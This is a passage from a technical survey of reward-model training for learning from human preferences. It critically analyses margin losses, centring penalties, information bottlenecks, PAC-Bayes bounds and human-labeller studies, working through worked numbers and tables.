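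The most recent of these methods, from October 2026, tries to make a small number of human critiques go further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train generative reward models on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference label. A second model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique receives a quality score of

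q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For a critique with three points covered, one missing and one wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. During reinforcement learning, a correct verdict earns 1 + λq and a wrong one earns nothing. The λq term therefore favors critiques with higher q among those that fit the preference label equally well, much as an auxiliary loss selects among encoders.

Li and colleagues report improvements on all seven reward-model benchmarks they used, with base models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. Their baselines include training on verdicts alone and two earlier methods that learn from human critiques. But a much larger language model converted the human critiques into lists of points, so part of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Writing a critique also takes a person longer than choosing between two responses, so collecting 12,000 of them is expensive. None of the controlled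 baselines is a scalar reward model with a text loss, such as GRM, so the results don't show how much that loss would still improve 2026 base models.

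## Language reward models with constraints on the scores or on information

A designer can constrain a reward model's scores instead of training the network to produce text or critiques as well. The constraints can limit how far apart the scores lie, where they are centred, how they change along a response, or how much information about the response they can depend on. Most of these constraints take little computation and need no extra text, so any benefit comes from the assumption behind them.

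### Requiring a wider gap

For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, labellers recorded how much better the preferred response was, on a scale with four levels. The reward loss subtracts a number m that depends on the level:

L = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

Meta's researchers tried two versions, one where m was 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 and one where it was 3, 2, 1 or 0. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the two responses are rated 5 and 2, so m is 3. The loss assumes that a stronger preference should mean a larger difference in score. Researchers usually call m a margin too, but m is a required gap, while the margin is the gap the model produces.

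Suppose the model already ranks a pair correctly, with a margin of 2 between the scores. The required gap determines how strongly training continues to increase that margin.

| Required gap m | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

With m = 3, this pair has the same influence as a pair scored in the wrong order by 1 point has under the plain loss. The gradient falls back to 0.12 only when the score difference reaches 5.

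In Meta's ablation on the helpfulness reward model, the required gap m improved accuracy on pairs that labellers found easy to separate, where m is largest, and the larger version of m improved it further. Meta removed the term for the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), because its benefit diminished as the data grew. An inductive bias should matter less with more data, but the paper gives no figures for this effect. The strength ratings are also extra information from people, so a method that uses them requires more from each labeller, even if it needs fewer pairs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using preference strength has not become standard practice.

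*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the required gap using the reward model's own confidence instead of the ratings, and reports better accuracy and downstream task results. The risk is that a model that is confident for a bad reason is pushed harder in the same direction.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) puts a different quantity inside the sigmoid. A separate score s measures how well a response fits the intention of the prompt, and the loss becomes

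L = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k · (s⁺ − s⁻))

The stated aim is to strengthen the influence of the prompt's intention on the reward, but the plus sign seems to weaken it. If fitting the labels requires a total of 2 inside the sigmoid and the added term supplies 1.5, the reward model needs a margin of only 0.5. It learns the part of the preference that s does not explain, so a designer who wants the score to reflect the intention would have to add k · s again when using the model. The method also switches the term off beyond a threshold, because a safe refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic.

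### Overconfidence and label smoothing

With the plain loss, 73% agreement among labellers produces a margin of about 1. If every label carries a required gap of 1, the same agreement produces a margin of 1.64, which under the plain loss would correspond to 84% agreement. More labels would not correct this exaggeration, because the loss itself causes it.

Label smoothing works in the opposite direction. It treats each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. With Δ for the margin,

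L = −(1 − ε) · log sigmoid(Δ) − ε · log sigmoid(−Δ)

If labellers always prefer the same response, the plain loss has no minimum, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. At a larger margin, such as 3, the gradient pulls the two scores back together. For the pair with 73% agreement, smoothing gives a margin of 0.77, so the model is underconfident and predicts only 68% agreement.

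Neither change reverses the order of a pair considered alone, but pairs in a network share an encoder, so a loss that keeps adjusting the scores of easy pairs also changes the features that hard pairs depend on. It is hard to predict whether the net effect helps or hurts. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues with 40,000 pairs, a margin loss helped Gemma and hurt Mistral, while label smoothing hurt Gemma and helped Mistral.

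### Removing an arbitrary constant

Comparisons leave the constant for each prompt undetermined. This is a nuisance for anyone who combines several reward models, and *Helping or Herding?* therefore adds a penalty of

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

with η = 0.01. (The printed formula adds it to an objective that training maximises, which would drive the scores away from zero, so the sign must be a slip.)

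Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 3.0 and 2.0, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A cautious designer might take the lower score for each response, but both lower scores come from the second model, so the first has no effect. Subtracting each model's mean score gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −0.4 and 0.4 for the second. The lower scores are now −0.4 and −0.5, one from each model, and they are nearly tied because the models disagree about which response is better.

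This penalty does not limit extreme scores. Its gradient is the same for both responses, so it shifts their scores together without changing the margin, and it is zero for scores of 50 and −50. It can, however, distort comparisons between responses from different pairs. Suppose four responses to a prompt should score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the labeller compares the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other. The penalty then pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Those two labels do not counteract this, but η is small enough that other labels easily can.

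Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use the same penalty to measure uncertainty. They train an ensemble of small reward heads on a frozen encoder and treat the spread of the heads' scores as a sign of what the model doesn't know. Two heads that agree on every margin but differ by a constant of 3 would look very uncertain without centring. The loss for head k, whose weights are φ_k, is

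L_k = L_pref + γ · (r_k(x, y⁺) + r_k(x, y⁻))² + ζ · ‖φ_k − φ̃_k‖²

The last term keeps each head near its random starting weights φ̃_k. Without it, the heads could converge to the same solution, and their spread would vanish even where the labels provide no information. The term's weight ζ decays over the labelling rounds as labels accumulate.

The pipeline matches or beats fixed ways of choosing pairs with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Like CLARIFY, it needs less data because of how it chooses queries. Melikidze and colleagues use the uncertainty to pick pairs of responses that probably differ a lot in quality, and a large language model labels them. They then train separate reward models on those pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the penalties affect these models only through the pairs they help to select.

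*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, also tested a centring penalty, with weights from 0 to 0.1. It also tried dividing scores by the logarithm of the response's length, but settled on a default recipe with no regularisation.

### Limiting extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use centring for a more ambitious purpose. They start from the geometry of a linear reward head, whose score is

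r(x, y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where W holds the head's weights, h is the hidden state at the end of the response and ψ is the angle between them. In their measurements, ‖W‖ stays within about 2% of its initial value of 1. Training therefore widens the margin mostly by moving the hidden states apart, and the lengths of these states become more varied. Hong and colleagues argue that this variation is the main source of poor scores on unfamiliar text.

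Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, or BSR. Each training batch B contains 128 pairs, and the penalty is the square of the average over all 256 scores:

L_BSR = [ (1 / 2|B|) · Σ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)) ]²

The weight λ is 0.001 in the main experiments.

Hong and colleagues' explanation of BSR does not match their formula. They state that the gradient for each response is proportional to its own score, which would pull outliers toward zero. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. BSR as printed squares the average score, so its gradient is the same for every score in the batch. Scores of 10, −10, 1 and −1 average zero, so BSR does not penalize them, whereas the average of their squares is 50.5.

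Taken literally, BSR mostly removes one constant that all prompts share. It has a second, fainter effect because the batches are random. If μ is the average score over the whole data set and V is the variance between pairs of their average scores, the expected penalty is

μ² + V/|B|

With 128 pairs and λ = 0.001, V has a weight of about 0.000008 in the total loss. Neither part acts directly on the margin within a pair. If the experiments used the printed formula, something other than a limit on extreme scores must explain the improvements below.

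### How the constraints fare on unfamiliar text

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, with labels from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They compared BSR with the plain loss and three alternatives:

- The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), stops pushing once the margin reaches m.
- The normalised loss divides the margin by √(r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)²), so larger scores bring no advantage.
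- The boosted loss adds −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺)) − log sigmoid(−r(x, y⁻)), which drives preferred responses above zero and dispreferred ones below it. Hong and colleagues predicted that it would do worse than the plain loss.

The hardest test uses new prompts, with responses from language models that were not used to produce the training data. The figures are values of Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the reward model orders the responses exactly as ArmoRM does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

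| Base model | Plain | Hinge | Normalised | Boosted | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.449 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.611 |

BSR helps by about 0.02 with three of the base models and makes no difference with the fourth. On familiar prompts and response models, it changes accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Changing the response models matters far more than the choice of loss. For Qwen2.5 3B with the plain loss, τ is 0.705 on new prompts with familiar response models and 0.587 when the response models are also new.

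The boosted loss did worse than the plain one in all 16 comparisons, across four base models and four test sets. This fits the prediction about wide gaps, but the boosted loss has another fault. It is based on the assumption that every preferred response should score above zero, so a mediocre answer must score above zero if it beats a terrible one, while an equally good answer must score below zero if it loses to an excellent one. The normalised loss also did worse than the plain one in every comparison, and the hinge loss did better in only five. Restraining the margin outright is therefore not enough to produce BSR's result.

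In a larger experiment, Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 80,000 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose pairs differ subtly. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
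| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The abstract reports an improvement of more than 5% on complex tasks. The score on hard pairs does rise by that much at the largest λ, but the score on easy pairs falls by almost as much, and the overall score stays the same. The row for λ = 0 is also a reward model that another team trained and released. The trend across the other three rows is better evidence because one team produced all three.

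A policy trained on the BSR reward with λ = 0.001 wrote answers with an average length of 1,337, compared with 2,180 under the plain reward. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. This gain of 0.6 points is the "7% increase" in the abstract, which is a relative figure. Perhaps BSR mainly reduces the reward model's bias toward long answers, which would help on pairs where the longer answer is worse and hurt where it is better. In a smaller experiment with ArmoRM as the judge, the policy trained on the plain reward stopped improving in the second half of training, while the one trained with BSR kept improving.

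### Smoothness along a response and between paraphrases

The penalties on neighbouring scores in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* and *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* constrain changes within a response instead of the overall level. In schematic form, such a penalty is

Σ_t w_t · (r_{t+1} − r_t)²

where r_t is the score after step t and w_t is a weight. Suppose a solution's score has to fall from 2 to 0 over four steps because of one mistake. With equal weights, the penalty is lowest if the score falls by 0.5 at every step, which blames three harmless steps. The cheapest path makes each drop proportional to 1/w_t. If the mistake was an improbable continuation with a weight of 0.1 and the other steps have a weight of 1, the score falls by 1.54 at the mistake and by 0.15 at each other step.

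This argument for weights based on a language model's probabilities, as in the intra-trajectory method, fails for common mistakes. When a solver makes a mistake that most solvers make, the continuation is probable, so its weight is high and the penalty smooths away the drop in score that the reward model should have learned. The temporal-difference targets in *TDRM* depend less on which steps look probable, but they pass errors in later scores back to earlier ones.

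Smoothness can also apply between inputs. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether reward models keep their rankings when text is reworded without changing its merit. The paper also trains a model on HelpSteer2, a data set of open-ended conversations, with a penalty that favours similar scores for paraphrases. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy under rewriting, even for transformations quite unlike paraphrase. The safety category was an exception, presumably because the training data contain no safety examples. A language model also preferred the outputs obtained with the regularised reward model. The assumption is safer than smoothness between steps, since a faithful paraphrase should deserve nearly the same score, but someone has to produce the paraphrases.

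### Limiting the information behind a score

Another kind of constraint leaves the scores free and restricts what they can depend on. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to reduce over-optimisation, places an information bottleneck between the encoder and the reward head. For each response, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for every latent feature z_j. The reward head sees only a random draw of z. The loss is

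L = L_pref + β · [KL(q(z | x, y⁺) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(q(z | x, y⁻) ‖ N(0, I))]

where q is the distribution that the encoder outputs and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. For a single feature, it equals

½ · (μ_j² + σ_j² − 2 log σ_j − 1)

A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds no penalty and gives the reward head no information. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3. The encoder keeps a feature only if it lowers the preference loss by more than β times its penalty, so the bottleneck favours scores that depend on few properties of the text. The aim is to remove accidental properties, such as the length of a response, but the encoder is likely to keep length if it predicts the labels well.

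*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model with two kinds of latent variable. A vector w holds the weights of several objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, and depends only on the prompt. A vector z describes the response. A small network computes a score from w and z. The training loss includes a KL term for w and one for each response's z, all with a weight of 1.

That weight makes the bottleneck very narrow. A model that ignores its input has KL terms of zero and a preference loss of log 2, or 0.69. The best possible model can't have a higher total loss, so its KL terms must average less than 0.69 per pair. That limit equals one bit, the most that a single choice between two responses can convey.

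VRM also has an auxiliary loss that trains the weights w to match the preferred response's relative ratings on each objective. These ratings measure how well the response did on each objective, which may differ from how much the labeller cared about that objective. For example, a preferred response that was honest but useless would push the weights towards honesty.

### The PAC-Bayes bound for VRM

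Liu and colleagues support their method with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that depends on how far a learned distribution moves from one that the researcher fixes in advance. With probability 1 − δ, it puts the ranking error on new pairs at no more than the training error plus

√[ (D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) ]

Here N is the number of training pairs and D is the sum of the KL terms over all pairs. They conclude that the complexity penalty is small when the training set is large.

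D is a sum over pairs, which undermines that conclusion. If the KL terms average k per pair, D equals N · k, and the expression approaches √(k/2) as N grows, so more labels do not reduce it below that value. For k = 0.69, the limit is 0.59, which permits more errors than coin-flipping would make. For k = 0.1, it is 0.22. The bound becomes informative only if the latent variables contain almost no information about each pair, and then they can't support accurate rankings unless most pairs are nearly indistinguishable.

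The bound also has a gap in its assumptions. It relies on a theorem McAllester proved in 1999 about a distribution over predictors. VRM's distribution is over the latent variables of each training pair, computed by an encoder that has already learned from those pairs. The formula has no term for the choice of encoder weights or scoring network, although a large network overfits through those choices. Liu and colleagues also claim that ordinary reward models have a looser bound because their KL divergence is fixed, but they don't calculate it.

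The experimental results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained both VRM and an ordinary reward model from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 annotations from GPT-4. On RewardBench, VRM was more accurate than the ordinary model in every category. The gain was largest in safety (85.4% against 76.7%) and smallest in difficult chat (94.2% against 93.0%). On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, VRM's accuracy was 92.4% and the ordinary model's was 89.0%.

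Policies trained with PPO on VRM's scores usually did better too. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 39.8% to 50.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the AlpacaEval 2 rate fell from 55.3% to 52.0%, but the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 60.4% to 84.0%.

Removing the loss on the ratings hardly changed VRM's accuracy, so the extra ratings do not explain the gain. The gain could come from the KL terms, which the reported ablation kept, or from the architecture, which has separate parts for the prompt's objectives and the response's features. Testing the same architecture without the KL terms would separate these two explanations.

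### Robustness tests and label counts

Of these constraints, only the required gap and label smoothing have results at two label counts with the same base models, and those results are mixed. Hong and colleagues used 51,200 pairs for one set of experiments and about 80,000 from a different source for the other. VRM's results come from a single data size. There is evidence that BSR, VRM and the paraphrase penalty improve behaviour on unfamiliar text or under optimisation, but these improvements may or may not carry over to a few thousand labels.

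Constraints probably differ in whether they reduce the number of labels needed. A penalty that only fixes the constant added to every score for a prompt cannot reduce the labels needed to rank responses to that prompt, since the constant doesn't affect their order. It can help only when scores are compared across prompts or reward models. An information bottleneck could reduce the labels needed, just as a head with 8 features needs fewer than one with 512, if it discards the right features. Training VRM and its baseline on 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 pairs would show whether the bottleneck has this effect.

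## Studies with human labellers

REED shows the clearest label savings in simulated control, where a program answered the comparisons. Whether those savings would hold with human labellers depends on how people's answers differ from the program's.

### Rules that people do not follow

*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy labels, describes the usual synthetic labellers. These include an oracle, which always prefers the clip with the higher true return, and a labeller that declares a tie when the two returns are close. For example, if a policy earns 600 over a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 30, and this labeller declares a tie when the clips' returns differ by less than 3. Another labeller flips the oracle's answer with a fixed probability.

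The oracle calculates reward from the simulator's own variables, such as the speed and height of a body. A reward model that learns to predict the next values of those variables therefore learns about the same quantities that determine the reward. People may judge by something the variables describe only indirectly, such as whether a gait looks natural, in which case predicting the next state might help less.

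Extra labels can correct random flips. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, 100 answers to the same comparison will include about 90 correct ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers labellers whose mistakes depend on the clips, such as confusing clips that look alike. Existing methods for filtering out wrong labels work much less well on these mistakes than on random ones. More labels might not help either, since people can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

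It is often unclear what counts as a mistake by a human labeller. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In the kind of pair the paper illustrates, most labellers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring clip can look clumsy or indirect. Those answers would be wrong if judged by true return. Displaying the return probably also made the volunteers choose the higher-return clip more often than they otherwise would have.

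Human labels can give worse or better results than synthetic ones. They gave worse results in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), where people made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at that rate did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge, so random error explains only part of the gap. An and colleagues found that one combination of preference model and policy learner did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones, and they warn against treating the two as interchangeable. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where eight participants rated behaviour instead of comparing it, simulated ratings worked only slightly better than human ones.

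*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also reports experiments with labels crowd-sourced from several people, and suggests that these may mix different preferences, which its algorithms may struggle to fit.

The form of the reward model can also matter a lot. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained several reward models on the same human labels with the plain preference loss. On a group of maze tasks, policies trained on a standard model, which scores each step separately, averaged 20 points. Policies trained on a transformer that takes earlier steps into account and gives some steps more weight than others averaged 49, and those trained on the true reward averaged 59. On robot manipulation, the transformer's advantage was only 2 points. Adding an auxiliary loss to the standard model would not change its assumption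 that every step counts equally.

### Marks of progress in a simulated house

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used human judgement on a much larger scale. Their agent moves around a simulated house, where a person asks it to fetch objects or answer questions. Raters watched recordings of five-minute episodes and marked where the agent made progress or an error. They made 5,104,000 marks, about 14 per episode, on 364,690 episodes totalling roughly 30,000 hours.

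Whole episodes are hard to compare because the rooms and requests differ, so the reward model compares moments within one episode. It computes a utility U from everything that has happened up to a given moment. If all the marks between times t₁ and t₂ are positive, the loss is

−log sigmoid(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

If they are all negative, U(t₁) and U(t₂) change places. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

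A single mark produces many such pairs. In a 50-step sequence with one positive mark after step 20, there are 20 steps before the mark and 30 after it, which gives 20 × 30 = 600 pairs. These pairs all repeat one judgement, so they carry less information than 600 separate labels. For the other 625 pairs, the paper's pseudocode adds a penalty proportional to (U(t₂) − U(t₁))². The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so this penalty favours zero reward wherever raters marked nothing, which is appropriate only if they marked everything important.

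Abramson and colleagues added two auxiliary losses, each with the same weight as the preference loss. Behavioural cloning trains the network to predict what a human player did next, using recordings of two people playing together. The contrastive loss trains it to tell whether an image and a piece of text come from the same recording. The network started from an agent already trained on both objectives, so switching them off would not have removed everything it had learned from them.

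Abramson and colleagues state that the reward model benefited from the two losses, but they report no results without them. They also tested a reward model that predicts the marks directly, which led to worse agents, but it kept both losses. It is therefore unknown how much the losses helped or how many marks they saved. Cloning also requires human work, because people have to be recorded carrying out the tasks.

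The effect of the whole system is much clearer. In live tests, people gave the agent instructions and judged whether it succeeded. An agent trained with both cloning and the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than an agent trained with cloning alone. That was 93% of the human success rate (the paper also gives 92%). On 162 difficult scenarios taken from recordings, human judges also scored the agent trained with both methods higher than a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

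Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on requests people made up. The narrow range of training tasks could explain much of this failure, so it doesn't prove that the hand-written rewards were wrong.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, ask people a different kind of question to train the encoder. A person watches three robot trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Call these p₁ and p₂, call the third n, and let d be the squared distance between two representations. The loss is

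L = max(0, d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₁, n) + α) + max(0, d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₂, n) + α)

where α is the required gap. Suppose α = 1, d(p₁, p₂) = 1, d(p₁, n) = 4 and d(p₂, n) = 1.5. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5, so training moves p₂ closer to p₁ and further from n.

The method suits a robot that serves several people. One person may want it to carry coffee low over the table, and another may want it to stay away from a laptop. Although they prefer different trajectories, they can agree on which two are similar. Bobu and colleagues therefore train one encoder on everyone's similarity judgements, freeze it, and fit a separate reward network to each person's preferences.

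In simulation, the methods that learn from human answers all received the same number of answers for training the encoder. With 1,000 answers, similarity questions led to more accurate rewards than preference questions did. With 100 answers on a complex robot arm, the encoder trained on similarity alone was no better than chance. But the simulated labeller judged similarity by the same four features that made up the true reward, and people are unlikely to be so consistent.

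Ten people, most with a technical background, took part in the user study. Each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about a simulated robot arm. All 1,000 similarity answers trained one shared encoder. For each person, 70 preference answers trained a reward network and the other 30 tested it. The baseline started from a randomly initialised encoder.

SIRL's encoder predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as the random encoder, and its rewards predicted people's choices more accurately (p = 0.025). It also did better for people whose similarity answers had not contributed to the encoder (p = 0.043). The effect was much smaller than in simulation. In the main test, all ten SIRL scores depend on the same encoder, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between training runs. Bobu and colleagues also told participants which two features mattered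 and assigned each participant a preference, which they acknowledge almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to discover.

### Counting the similarity answers

Excluding the test answers, the baseline used 700 human answers in total and SIRL used 1,700. A fair comparison would have given the baseline another 100 preference answers per person, which might have closed the gap. The user study also tested only one number of preference answers, so it does not show that SIRL reduces how many are needed.

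Similarity answers could still reduce total labelling effort if many people share the encoder. If the encoder saved each new person a hypothetical 50 preference answers, it would take 20 people to offset the 1,000 similarity answers. It would take 30 people if each similarity question took 50% longer than a preference question, because there are three trajectories to watch instead of two. The results for people outside the encoder's training set suggest that sharing works.

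### Reasons, and a penalty that needs none

Labellers can also explain their choices. In a study by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, labellers compared clips of a simulated off-road robot and selected reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model has one head for the reward and another that predicts the reasons. Its loss is

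L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

L_reason measures how badly the second head predicts the selected reasons. L_reg needs no human input. It is the sum of the average squared reward and the average squared change between successive rewards, so it favours small, smooth rewards.

The data set has 350 comparisons, 90% of them used for training. The paper does not state how many people labelled them. The policy learns from the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three raters then compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them. The table shows success rates and the raters' preference rates in per cent.

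| Training loss | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Raters, weight 0.1 | Raters, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| With reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| With penalty | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

With a weight of 0.1, adding both the penalty and the reasons raised success from 66.7% to 78.3%, but the penalty alone gave 75.0%. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone gave 81.7%, and adding reasons lowered this to 73.3%. The preference labels by themselves seem to have contributed nothing to success, since the task reward alone gave 67.5%.

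Nayak and colleagues mention 30 attempts per method and several policy seeds, but don't say how many seeds. All the standard deviations they report for the success rates in the table are consistent with two runs of 30 attempts each. For example, runs of 86.7% and 76.7% would give the reported 81.7% with a standard deviation of 7.1. If there were two runs per method, the rise from 66.7% to 78.3% is from 40 to 47 successes out of 60, with a standard error of about 8 points.

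Combining the results for both weights gives a less noisy estimate. Policies trained with reasons succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those trained without them. Policies trained with the penalty succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those trained without it. The standard error of each difference is about 4 points, not counting variation between training runs. These results give some evidence that the penalty raises success, but none that reasons do.

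The penalty's effect is also puzzling, because a penalty with a weight of 0.001 could hardly change the network in about 800 updates at a learning rate of 0.0002 unless its gradients were very large. The formulas for the ablation leave out that weight, so the penalty may have been much stronger in this test than in the stated method.

The raters liked every version with an extra term far more than the preference-only version. But adding reasons to the penalty did not improve their ratings either. The reported spreads of 4 to 8 points measure disagreement between the three raters, who judged paths from the same few policies. These spreads don't show how much the ratings would vary with new training runs.

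Reasons should help most when labels cannot distinguish between two features, as in the example of the block and the gripper. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) creates a similar problem by making an object's colour match its size during training and then swapping the colours. Its loss splits each trajectory's representation into a part aligned with the stated reason, such as "picks up the large box", and a remainder. The preference loss uses only the first part. In one version, a penalty also makes the two trajectories' scores on the remainder equal, so colour cannot explain the choice.

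Hwang and colleagues report accuracy up to 1.5 times that of the baselines after such changes. One baseline ignores the reasons, and the other also learns from them, but through a simpler auxiliary loss. The second comparison is fairer because both methods receive the same information from the labeller. Their framework accepts answers from either a person or a program, so the results do not depend on how people choose and phrase their reasons.

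### How many controlled studies there are

Nayak and colleagues' study appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that collected new labels from people and trained a reward model with and without an extra loss. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), removing a cloning loss made performance worse, but a neural network stood in for the human expert, and the loss trained a policy instead of a reward model. Liu and colleagues also trained VRM without its loss on attribute ratings. They credit that loss with steadier policy training and more interpretable scores, but their labels came from GPT-4.

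Other recent user studies change the questions instead of the loss. In *CRED* (2026), each participant answered six comparisons per task. On a tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 with the new method of choosing questions, and 0.75 and 0.51 with two older methods. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), each participant answered ten comparisons per task in each of four conditions. In some conditions, an explanation first named the feature that the robot was unsure about. Both studies gave participants the objectives in advance, which makes it possible to check the learned reward but also makes the participants' job much like a synthetic labeller's.

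Existing datasets of human labels offer some further evidence. For example, Nath and colleagues' contrastive loss improved accuracy on the human choices in Helpful-Harmless, but they trained each method only once and tested only one number of labels.

None of these studies measures how many human labels an auxiliary loss saves. Nayak and colleagues, for example, trained every version on the same comparisons. To measure the saving, a study would need to vary the number of labels, use several labellers and repeat the training runs. If labellers also give reasons or answer similarity questions, the baseline should receive as many extra comparisons as they could have answered in that time.

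## Comparisons that found no gain, or another cause for it

An auxiliary loss can look useful just because the baseline was poorly tuned. Several groups have therefore tested extra objectives against stronger baselines, and much of the apparent benefit disappeared. Most of these groups trained policies, so their findings apply to reward models only by analogy.

### Imitation learning with a strong baseline

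*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) tested five objectives for agents that learn from demonstrations and see only images. One objective predicts the next image, one infers the action between two images, and one reconstructs the current image. The other two are contrastive. One matches altered copies of the same image, and the other matches images eight steps apart.

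The ten tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, from Procgen (games with randomly generated levels) and from MAGICAL (tasks in which a small robot moves shapes around). The main learner copies the demonstrator's actions by behavioural cloning, and the baseline adds image augmentation, which slightly shifts, rotates, blurs or recolours each image.

The table gives average scores for seven of the tasks. The last column shows the range of scores across the five objectives when each is trained jointly with cloning and augmentation.

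| Task | Cloning alone | With augmentation | With augmentation and an auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 617 | 690 | 716–724 |
| Finger, spin | 940 | 730 | 725–755 |
| Reacher, easy | 452 | 874 | 889–912 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 3.3–10.9 |
| Miner, new levels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.0–2.0 |
| MatchRegions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.01–0.44 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.35–0.77 |

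On the reacher task, augmentation adds 422 points and the auxiliary losses add at most 38 more. On new levels of Fruitbot and Miner, all five losses lower the score. On MatchRegions, the contrastive loss on images eight steps apart scored 0.01 in joint training. The same objective scored 0.41 when Chen and colleagues used it only to pretrain the encoder, so the joint training seems to have caused the low score.

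Augmentation can also be the wrong baseline. In the finger task, the finger's angle determines the best action, and rotating the image changes that angle. On this task, every auxiliary loss scores about 200 points below plain cloning.

The MAGICAL tasks most closely resemble a shortage of labels. The agent has five human demonstrations, totalling 200 to 600 actions, while the encoder can also learn from 150,000 steps of random behaviour. Pretraining on those steps scored 0.41 to 0.42 on MatchRegions, against 0.43 for the baseline. On MoveToRegion it scored 0.81 to 0.83, against 0.74, but cloning without augmentation also reached 0.81, so turning augmentation off gave about the same gain as pretraining.

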